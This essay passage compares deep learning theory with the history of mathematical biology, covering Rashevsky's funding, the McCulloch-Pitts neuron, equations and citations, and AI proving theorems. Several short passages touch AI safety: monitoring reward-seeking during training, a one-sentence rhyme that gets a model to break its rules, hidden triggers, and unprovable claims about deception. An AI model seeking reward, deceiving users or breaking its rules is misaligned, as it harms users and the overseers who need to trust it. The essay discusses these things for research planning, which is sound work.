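Even before theory can support a guarantee, testers could use it to decide where to look. Suppose theorists have good reason to believe that a model's failures occur only within a particular 1% of requests. If 10,000 random tests within that 1% find no failures, the limit of 3 in 10,000 applies there, which means 3 in a million across all requests. That is 100 times lower than the limit from the same number of tests spread across all requests. If the theorists are wrong, the lower limit doesn't hold, so a sensible company would also test the other 99%.

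Developers can also watch for traits before they become common. The equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* can help identify rare behaviours that the reward is likely to strengthen, and Soubki and colleagues recommend monitoring, throughout training, traits that the reward doesn't target. Højmark and colleagues similarly advise developers to look for reward-seeking during training instead of waiting until a model is in use. Testers can use even an inexact forecast to choose which behaviours to watch, if it correctly ranks the ten most likely to grow.

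Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to provide tools for predicting a dataset's effects, which could make it easier to choose training data that discourage a bad trait. If theorists could explain why networks form the features they do, interpretability researchers would have better grounds for trusting their tools' results.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the same theory can speed up the development of more capable models. Hyperparameter transfer, one of the field's clearest practical successes, reduces the compute needed to tune large models but does not specifically make them safer. Second, readers may trust a mathematical argument more than they should, especially if they mistake an average-case prediction for a worst-case bound. Neither is a reason to reject partial theory, but a funder who wants safety should pay for the work that connects a theory to a harm, since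 that work may not happen otherwise.

The drug and DNA methods showed that people can reasonably rely on statistical claims without a worst-case bound if the errors have been measured and conditions stay similar. A group that offers a safety case for an AI system should therefore state which harm the case covers, how large a network the method has worked on, and how the claim changes if an adversary chooses the inputs or the model can distinguish the test from ordinary use. A programme is failing at this step if its proofs cover increasingly large networks but only properties that are easy to define, and nobody in it is studying how those properties relate to harm.

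## Funding, journals and training

Westinghouse laid Rashevsky off in March 1934, and by April he was at the University of Chicago on a one-year fellowship from a Rockefeller board. His most important patron was Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, who wanted to bring the methods of physics into biology. The foundation continued to support Rashevsky in small amounts until 1952.

### Grants first, assessments afterwards

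Weaver asked for outside opinions, but they tended to arrive after the foundation had promised the money. Osterhout's advice that Rashevsky should work with a competent biologist reached Weaver about five months after the fellowship began. In October 1936 the foundation agreed to put $2,000 towards Rashevsky's first book. Linderstrøm-Lang wrote his damaging assessment of Rashevsky's work that November. Abraham recounts that Weaver forwarded it to Rashevsky, hoping it would do him good.

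The university also failed to bring Rashevsky together with experimenters. Anton Carlson, who ran the physiology department, invited him to join it and forced him out about a year later. Jack Cowan, who eventually succeeded Rashevsky at Chicago, told a story in which Carlson walked into Rashevsky's office, saw only a desk and a chair, and asked where his apparatus was. "What apparatus?" Rashevsky replied. "I am a mathematical biologist." Carlson later agreed to take him back, but in a different building.

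By 1938 Weaver opposed any special help for Rashevsky himself, but was keen to keep paying for the training of Alston Householder, a mathematician in the group who was reading the biological literature seriously.

### A journal of their own

Rashevsky's students soon had trouble getting their papers published. In 1938 the editor of the journal *Growth* told Rashevsky that the papers he had sent showed "excellence", but that very few subscribers would appreciate them. The next year Rashevsky arranged with the psychologist Louis Thurstone to start the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics* as a supplement to Thurstone's journal *Psychometrika*.

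Rashevsky edited the *Bulletin* and wrote much of it, sometimes several papers in one issue. His former student Alvin Weinberg conceded that these papers did not get the peer review that established journals required, but thought that the alternative was often not to publish at all. Both points seem fair, since the journal gave a new field a place to publish but also meant that Rashevsky no longer had to persuade a sceptical physiologist first. Weaver complained in 1950 of his habit of writing many very short papers that cited his other ones.

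An independent editor, or one experimental referee for each paper, might have kept most of the benefit and removed some of the harm.

### Weaver's twenty scientists

In December 1948 Weaver called Rashevsky's group the most important centre for mathematical biology in the United States. He suggested a grant of $7,500 over three years, roughly $100,000 in today's money, if Rashevsky could raise as much elsewhere. Another foundation matched it.

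Robert Hutchins, the university's chancellor, came to Weaver in September 1950 because he could not get a critical estimate of the work's value. Weaver guessed that, of 20 well-informed scientists, five would have no use for it and 15 would want somebody to support it. Only five of those 15 would be very confident of success. Hutchins then asked whether the Rockefeller Foundation would contribute substantially, and Weaver said this was "very unlikely".

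This was one man's guess, not a survey. If he was right, most experts wanted the work to continue with someone else paying for it, which is not a foolish attitude to risky research. But Rashevsky had been at Chicago for 16 years by then, and Hutchins might have learned more by asking which of Rashevsky's predictions experimenters had tested.

When Weaver ended the support, he explained that the foundation's job was to help with the early, adventurous stages. Rashevsky now had money from other agencies, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research. Weaver reasoned that such agencies backed only work that had substantially proved its worth, so Rashevsky's must have passed the pioneering stage. Yet about a year earlier, Weaver had guessed that only a quarter of informed scientists would be very confident in it. The other agencies may well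 have taken the foundation's grants as evidence of success, as Weaver took theirs.

### The cuts after 1953

The group shrank in the mid-1950s, though sources disagree about how much. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wrote in February 1955 that the staff had gone from 20 to 3. A year later, Rashevsky's supporters reported that the group had had seven full-time members and one part-time member in June 1953, and three full-time members after the cuts. Abraham writes that the committee fell to two. The dean of medicine denied that the cuts were excessive. The supporters' count is probably the best, because their evidence for it persuaded a reluctant official at *Science* to let their letter of protest appear in April 1956.

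There are at least four explanations for the decline:

- **Weak contact with experiment.** Rashevsky had few allies among the biologists whose support would have counted most.
- **Molecular biology.** The new field was rising quickly and made his work look esoteric.
- **The university's deficit.** Hutchins left a large one, and his successor, Lawrence Kimpton, cut staff and salaries.
- **Politics.** Two members of the group invoked the Fifth Amendment, which lets a witness refuse to give self-incriminating evidence, and people accused Rashevsky of harbouring communists. His student Robert Rosen recalled that the university asked him to get rid of the accused members, that he refused, and that the university then cut his budget. The NIH also failed to renew two grants.

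The dates help to separate these explanations. The university was already limiting how many young people Rashevsky could take on in 1948, and by the end of 1951 Weaver had told him to expect no more money. The structure of DNA, published in 1953, and the accusations, which Rosen's account links to the cuts of 1954, can't easily explain those earlier decisions. Doubts about the work probably explain them, at least in part, but not why a group of about eight suddenly lost more than half its members. The deficit and the accusations are more plausible causes of that loss.

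Choosing between those two is harder. The letter in *Science* praised the work and regretted the cuts, and Abraham infers that its signatories believed the cuts had been made for scientific reasons. But McCulloch had warned privately that if they raised the political charge, officials would point to the budget, so the signatories may have avoided politics for tactical reasons. It would help to know whether other small groups at Chicago with no accused members lost as large a share of their staff.

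Rashevsky rebuilt the group after the cuts and stayed until 1964, when he resigned because the university would not appoint the successor he had chosen. The *Bulletin* is still published, now as the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*.

### Walter Pitts and the neuron of 1943

The most valuable result from Rashevsky's circle came from Walter Pitts, a teenager who had taught himself logic and attended classes at Chicago without registering. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose book Pitts had criticised in person, introduced him to Rashevsky. By about 1940 Pitts was working in the group on circuits of nerve cells (Abraham 2002, *(Physio)logical Circuits*).

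McCulloch, who had moved to Chicago in 1941, had been trying for years to describe the brain in terms of logic but did not know enough logic to do it. He and Pitts published their solution in the *Bulletin* in 1943. Their model neuron either fires or stays silent at each step. In their simplest examples, it fires if it received at least two exciting signals in the step before and no inhibiting one. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to C:

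- If A and B each have one exciting connection to C, then C fires only when both have fired. It computes "A and B".
- If each has two exciting connections, either is enough, and C computes "A or B".
- If A has two exciting connections and B has an inhibiting one, C computes "A and not B".

Networks of such units can represent much more complicated logical statements. McCulloch and Pitts assumed that the connections never changed, so their network, unlike today's, could not learn by adjusting them.

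McCulloch said that he and Pitts had been able to publish their model "thanks to Rashevsky's defense of logical and mathematical ideas in biology". Rashevsky's group also gave Pitts a place to work, and McCulloch recalled meeting him there, although their friend Jerome Lettvin remembered introducing them himself. But the model departed from Rashevsky's approach. Rashevsky treated excitation as a continuous quantity and used differential equations, whereas McCulloch and Pitts started from the finding that a nerve cell fires fully or not at all. Two years later, Rashevsky remarked that their theory rested more directly on experiment than some of his own.

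McCulloch had spent much of the 1930s at Yale mapping connections in monkey brains, and had published more than 20 papers with the physiologist Dusser de Barenne. The success therefore came from pairing a mathematician with an experienced experimenter, which is nearly what Osterhout had recommended for Rashevsky in 1934.

Others learned from the group at a distance. Minsky recalls in *The influence of Nicholas Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics* that he found Rashevsky's book by chance in a library as a student. He had never seen ordinary mathematics applied like this to questions such as how a cell splits in two without spilling its contents. Householder later made important contributions to numerical analysis.

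A stalled programme can still be useful because of the people it trains and brings together. A funder could easily miss this at the time. In 1950, seven years after McCulloch and Pitts published their paper, Weaver described Rashevsky's students to Hutchins as "a very queer lot on the whole", with one or two exceptions. It would also be a mistake to expect this benefit, since we remember Pitts because his case was so unusual.

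### Do equations drive readers away?

In 1936 Weaver suggested that Rashevsky write his book so that an intelligent physiologist with a reasonable grounding in mathematics and physics could follow it. This would have needed an introduction, which Rashevsky decided against. One reviewer found the book "not easy reading".

Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, examined how the number of equations in a paper relates to how often it is cited. They counted the equations per page in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, then looked up how often other scientists had cited each paper by May 2011, allowing for its length and journal. They also separated theoretical from non-theoretical citing papers by searching titles and abstracts for the word "model", a rough test that was right for about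 85% of a sample they checked.

| Each extra equation per page | Change in all citations (95% confidence interval) | Change in citations from non-theoretical papers |
|---|---|---|
| In the main text | −28% (−43% to −8%) | −35% (−50% to −16%) |
| In an appendix | −1% (−35% to +52%) | +7% (−32% to +70%) |

Fawcett and Higginson concluded that equations in an appendix do no harm, and suggested moving some equations there from the main text or adding more explanation between them. But the interval for appendices is so wide that it includes the 28% drop found for the main text, so the study can't really show that equations have a different effect in an appendix.

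Three letters to the journal raised other objections. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, let the effect vary between journals and found that citations seemed to rise with the density of equations in *The American Naturalist*, which prints more theory. He also pointed out that biologists may be less interested in theory, rather than finding it hard to read, and that it is impossible to tell which from citation counts. Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, objected that a correlation does not show what causes it, and that people often cite work they misunderstand. Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, attributed the problem to readers and feared that referees would check equations less carefully in an appendix. They also gave an example of too little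 mathematics from their own work, a model of malaria immunity expressed entirely in analogies that they had never managed to turn into equations.

The argument later spread to physics. Another group found that equations had no effect on citations of papers in *Physical Review Letters*, but Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, analysed the same data formally and found 6% fewer citations for each extra equation per page. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, answered that citation trends are not reliable enough to show that the mathematics was responsible.

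The objections about cause seem right to me, but they cast little doubt on the pattern itself. Biologists who weren't doing theory cited equation-heavy papers less, and experimenters are unlikely to test a theory they don't read.

Simon and colleagues warn newcomers to deep learning theory that the conference system "tends to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity". They also describe a pressure to tack some engineering benefit onto a scientific paper, which they think usually dilutes the science without affecting practice. This is the opinion of experienced insiders, not a measurement. If they are right, a young theorist can build a career on difficult theorems that few experimenters will use, much as Rashevsky's students could by publishing in the *Bulletin*.

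### Who pays for deep learning theory now

The largest grant described here comes from the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science in New York. Its Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, directed by the Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli, began in September 2025. The foundation says such collaborations receive up to $2 million a year for four years and may be extended for three more. EPFL, a Swiss university, counts 17 principal investigators on three continents, while Johns Hopkins University (2025) counts 22. If shared equally, the maximum annual amount would give each investigator between $90,000 and $120,000, including overheads, which would pay for perhaps one junior researcher.

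The Simons collaboration wants to found a new field, as Rashevsky did. Pehlevan Group's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* (2025) describes a plan to treat AI as a complex physical system, to understand and improve how large networks "learn, compute, scale, reason, and imagine". That list does not include safety, so funders who care mainly about safety cannot assume that this money covers it.

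Safety-motivated groups work on a smaller scale and with less secure funding. Timaeus, which was announced in October 2023, applies singular learning theory to alignment. In its first progress report, it said a main uncertainty was whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. That is a much better starting point than Rashevsky's view that contact with reality could wait. Timaeus has also advertised for engineers alongside scientists, at salaries of $70,000 to $140,000. But in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, it asked for money to extend its reserves from six months to about a year, and offered to spend it on immediate safety problems. A group in that position has a strong reason to test its ideas quickly, but would find it hard to wait as long for data as population geneticists did.

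Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, puts more of its effort into training researchers. Its fellowships bring people from fields such as physics and biology into AI safety and pair them with AI safety mentors.

Funders can also pay for a specific result. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects of one to three years on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models. This approach ties the research to a harm from the start, but it suits a method that is nearly ready better than a theory that might need ten years.

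The US government's National Science Foundation supports an institute for AI and fundamental physics, which Simon and colleagues name among the organisations that hold their community together.

None of this guarantees that theorists will work with experimenters, but combining theory with experiment is easier in deep learning because experiments on small networks are cheap and quick enough for theorists to run themselves. But companies own the largest models, and training one costs far more than any of these grants. A theorist who has only tested small networks may therefore need a partner inside a company, just as Rashevsky needed one in a physiology laboratory.

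*Interdisciplinary Case Study* describes joint NIH grants that link a mathematician's group to a laboratory studying zebrafish embryos. As a result, the mathematician's group runs more like a scientific laboratory than a traditional mathematics department. A funder of deep learning theory could also name both a theorist and an experimenter on each grant, and ask them to agree before funding begins on a prediction that the experimenter will test. The Simons collaboration's first four years end in 2029, and the results of a few such tests would be a good basis for deciding whether to extend it.

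## How neural networks differ from organisms as objects of theory

Kettlewell had to release moths and trap them again to estimate how many survived. Someone training a neural network can save every weight at every step, then repeat the run with one thing changed. Deep learning theorists can therefore collect better evidence than any of the biologists described so far. But engineers keep redesigning the networks, and the networks learn from human writing and pictures that nobody can describe mathematically. The behaviour that worries safety researchers most is also hard to define.

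### What researchers can observe and repeat

Researchers know exactly how training changes a network's weights, because engineers wrote the rule. One researcher's essay, *thoughts on learning mechanics*, contrasts this with physics, where the special case is often found first and the more fundamental law later. Newton's laws of motion, for example, came long before relativity, which showed that they hold only at speeds far below that of light. Deep learning theorists already have the fundamental law and are looking for special cases in which it becomes simple.

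Rashevsky did not know what force divides a cell, so he had to guess both the form of his equations and the constants in them.

Theorists also benefit because experiments on networks are easy to repeat with one condition changed. For example, researchers retrained an image network with random labels, and the result ruled out a whole class of theoretical bounds. Biologists studying the spread of black moths in nineteenth-century Manchester had no way to repeat it without the soot and see whether the moths would still take over.

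Complete access to a network does not explain its behavior, though. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 700 gigabytes. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) points out that anyone with this file can run the model and see its output, but would struggle to explain why the model produced it. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. A squid's axon is also complex, with huge numbers of ion channels, but Hodgkin and Huxley found three changing fractions that described the channels' combined effect. Nobody has found a similarly small set of quantities that describes a large network.

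Easy experiments also help only the people who do them, as Lillie did with sea-urchin eggs and Rashevsky did not.

### What makes networks harder to study

Squid axons did not change between 1939, when Hodgkin and Huxley first put an electrode inside one, and 1952, but developers release new language models every few months and often alter the design or the training. Roberts notes that one new design, the transformer, arguably made much of the existing expertise in language modelling obsolete.

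*On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, an essay available by February 2023, argues that careful mathematics is slow, while engineering practice changes so fast that it is hard to know how general a theory should be. According to the essay, mathematicians therefore tend to add rigour to observations that others have already made.

A theory can still apply after engineers redesign a network if different networks turn out alike, and Simon and colleagues collect evidence that they often do. In one experiment, image generators with quite different designs produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their representations also become more similar to those of vision models. This second result is less secure, though, because recent work found that it depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

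The data are a more serious difficulty. Even nine black-and-white pixels can form 512 images, and by Roberts's count there are about 10¹⁵⁴ ways to sort these into two classes. Networks can learn only because the classes people care about have structure, and theorists still have no good general description of that structure. The closest candidate in *thoughts on learning mechanics* is a family of simple models in which the correct output is a function of one weighted sum of the inputs. Such a model might roughly describe how house prices depend on size and age, but it doesn't describe the structure of English sentences.

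Readers argued about this in the comments on *Quick Paper Review*, a critical review of Simon and colleagues' paper. One commenter thought that theorists had built an impressive account of learning. Because that account explains little about the best language models, the commenter suspected that the missing complexity is in the data. For example, writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but a theorist who had only each task's loss function would have no principled way to tell.

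The reviewer replied that the experiment with random labels had already shown in 2016 that the data matter, and that the learning method matters too, since a rock learns nothing from any data. The reviewer also asked why a theory of data should do better if theories of learning have been of little practical use. That question is fair, but the commenter's example at least describes a test. A useful theory of data should predict when learning one task will help a network with another, and experimenters could easily check those predictions.

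Mathematical biologists could readily observe what they studied, such as whether a nerve fires or how many moths are pale. A theory of deep learning that addresses safety also has to cover properties like deception, and nobody has a formula for whether an answer is deceptive. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a much easier case, asking readers to write a function that tells dogs from cats using the pixels of an image. People developed deep learning partly because they could not write such functions.

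For the CiPA heart-drug model, experts got round a similar problem by sorting 28 drugs into risk classes. People can sort a neural network's answers in the same way, which is enough to estimate how often it deceives them. But someone has to define deception mathematically before anyone can prove anything about it.

### Whether physics or biology is the better model

Roberts, a theoretical physicist, argues that physics is simple because its laws allow few kinds of interaction. In a row of 100 small magnets, for example, the number of interaction strengths a physicist has to measure depends on which magnets can affect each other.

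| Which magnets interact | Strengths to measure |
|---|---|
| Any group, each with its own strength | About 10³⁰ |
| Any pair, each with its own strength | 4,950 |
| Neighbours only, each pair with its own strength | 99 |
| Neighbours only, all with the same strength | 1 |

In the first case, the physicist would have to do nearly every possible experiment before predicting anything. The real world is more like the last case. The electric charge is the same on the moon as on Earth, and once physicists have measured it, they can predict the outcome of almost any experiment with light and matter.

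Roberts hopes to find a similar simplicity in networks that are much wider than they are deep. The leading correction to the infinite-width limit adds interactions only among groups of four neurons. Relative to their width, good networks should be deep enough to learn features, but not so deep that different random starting weights lead to very different behavior. Roberts thinks working up from the smallest parts would be far too hard a way to study a human brain but is "likely just right" for machine learning.

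This theory gives average-case predictions over many random starting weights. It does not establish how simple a particular network is after training on human text.

*Interpretability through two lenses* also argues for a physics-style approach. According to the essay, most interpretability researchers work like biologists, breaking a model down into features and the circuits that connect them. They have found sources of false answers and learned to adjust a model's personality and speaking style. But they need extra networks to find the features, and end up with millions of features to interpret. A physicist would look for a few summary variables, like the pressure and temperature of a gas, and ideally for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models.

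One commenter objected that safety failures are often narrow. If a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to break its rules, a theory that averages over millions of parameters will miss the event people need to prevent. The commenter also thought that a variable is useful only if developers can steer it easily and predictably. The author replied that the second law of thermodynamics was meant only to illustrate a general guiding principle, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion, and that features and circuits are still useful.

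The commenter is right about averages, but the second law of thermodynamics is a better example than the author's reply suggests. A steam engine working between 177 °C and 27 °C can turn at most a third of its heat into work. For practical purposes, this is a worst-case bound on every design, including those nobody has tried. A similar law for neural networks would be very valuable to safety researchers, but none of the theories described so far includes one for harmful answers.

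*On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* raises the more basic doubt that mathematics, which works remarkably well on nature, may not work as well on large networks that people have trained. A commenter replied that networks are physical systems like any other, and asked how anyone could separate natural from man-made things in a way that affects whether mathematics applies. Roberts argues for optimism by noting that thermodynamics grew out of the study of steam engines.

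Who made a system seems to be a poor guide to whether it behaves regularly. It is better to look for regularities directly, and scaling laws show that neural networks have some. The commenter who wanted a theory of data drew a more useful distinction between general behavior and behavior that depends on the details of a particular system. Almost any substance behaves like a gas under the right conditions, but the stress at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on the flaws in that piece. Steam engineers likewise had to deal with both the general gas laws and the bursting of particular boilers.

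Physics is therefore a good guide for predicting a network's loss or its best learning rate, which vary smoothly and involve the whole network. Biology is probably a better guide for checking whether a particular network contains a hidden trigger. *Quick Paper Review* makes the related criticism that learning mechanics offers no hope of auditing the algorithms inside any one network, though the reviewer has since become slightly more positive about deep learning theory. Researchers can also combine the two approaches, as Hodgkin and Huxley did.

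### Slow theories and fast engineering

The theories in the earlier sections took between a few months and several decades to confirm, and AI changes a great deal in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts.

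The trend seems solid, although the individual horizons are less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human working time are consistently too high or too low.

Hodgkin and Huxley took about four years to get from their first voltage-clamp experiments to their finished equations. If AI time horizons kept growing at the present rate for four years, they would increase about ten-thousandfold. The trend may not last that long, but a safety theory that took four years to develop could arrive after the systems it was meant for.

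Simon and colleagues expect a theory of learning mechanics to solve their list of ten open problems in the next decade, and note that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. Even the faster schedule is long by the standards of AI. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* describes its proposal as a bet that powerful AI will take a long time to arrive. Its author thinks the work needs experienced researchers who commit to a direction for a while without reconsidering it, which is risky if the engineering changes in the meantime.

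Some parts of deep learning change much more slowly than individual models do. Engineers still train networks by gradient descent or close variants, and most language models are still transformers, as they were when Roberts wrote in 2021. A theory of either is more likely to stay relevant than a theory of one company's latest model. Theorists can also test their ideas sooner than biologists could. Yang and Hu published their theory of the rich limit in 2020, and by 2022 they had used it to tune a model with billions of parameters.

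### AI as a theorist

AI could also shorten the wait by doing some of the theory. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) recounts that the proof came as a four-page note and code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper. The code ran to 17 million lines. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct.

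An AI's ability to work out many theories would not have solved Rashevsky's problem, because he already had enough mathematics. His arbitrary assumptions left many theories of cell division possible. An AI could have developed them all, but he would have had no measurements to choose between them.

Cheaper experiments might have helped him more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The model or human expert being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one specialised chip for at most 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

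Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took an expert 40 hours. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the models' final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

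The problems were well suited to AI, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose ones with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. They also supplied the problems, and choosing a good problem is a large part of a theorist's work. Models do worse at that kind of judgement:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which was better 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They estimated that human researchers agree with each other 77% of the time.
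- METR asked models to design new tests of AI abilities, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Rashevsky's history shows why judgement about what to measure matters. Young had proved that even unlimited experiments on the timing of nerve excitation would leave the mechanism uncertain. To find it, someone had to think of measuring the current carried by each type of ion.

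Experiments may not stay easy to run either. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of some AI research without a shortage of computing power holding it back, but that a shortage could slow it later. Some methods may also work only at very large scale, in which case theorists could not learn about them from small networks, however many they trained.

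AI has already produced new theory in subjects close to physics. *An AI-discovered smooth random fast dynamo* (2026) is about how a moving fluid can amplify a magnetic field. ChatGPT generated the original idea for the proof almost without help, and the human author corrected minor errors and simplified the argument. One search for similar results in deep learning theory found none, but it could easily have missed some.

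### Whether AI will understand itself first

These results strengthen an old objection to funding human theorists. If AI can already prove famous conjectures and choose good experiments, it may work out a theory of neural networks before a ten-year programme finishes, and the money might be better spent on something else.

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that deep learning theory is already useful and will become more so. *Quick Paper Review* disputes this and reports that engineers who work on language models have not found these theories useful. The reviewer makes an exception for rules about scaling hyperparameters, but thinks engineers could have found those by trial and error or from simple models.

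Simon and colleagues also thought it unlikely that AI would suddenly solve deep learning theory on its own. They expected human experts to work with AI through a transitional period. The Riemann proof fits that description, since Alpöge worked with Claude, but the human part in the dynamo proof was already small, so this reply may not hold for long.

Their remaining reply, that human overseers will need a theory they can read, is the strongest. Recent mathematics suggests that AI may not supply a readable theory by default. Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that nobody had yet understood it. The dynamo paper reports that current models struggle to write clear, concise proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results used in AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*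 with those used in the proofs in a standard English edition. The AI and human proofs were more likely to differ on propositions that needed more complex proofs.

People can trust a proof that nobody understands, but only if they understand what it proves. The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify Alpöge's proof in a day partly because experts had already written and checked a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so they only had to confirm that his code proved that statement. No such statement exists for "this model will not deceive its users". If an AI wrote both the definition of deception and the proof, the proof could be flawless even if the definition left out the kind of deception that matters.

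People could test some AI-made theories without following the derivation, by asking for numerical predictions before an experiment and comparing them with the results, as Hodgkin and Huxley did with the speed of the nerve impulse. This would work well for predictions of the loss or the best learning rate, but badly for predictions of failures too rare to appear in a test. For those, overseers would have to rely on the theory's argument, so they would need to understand it.
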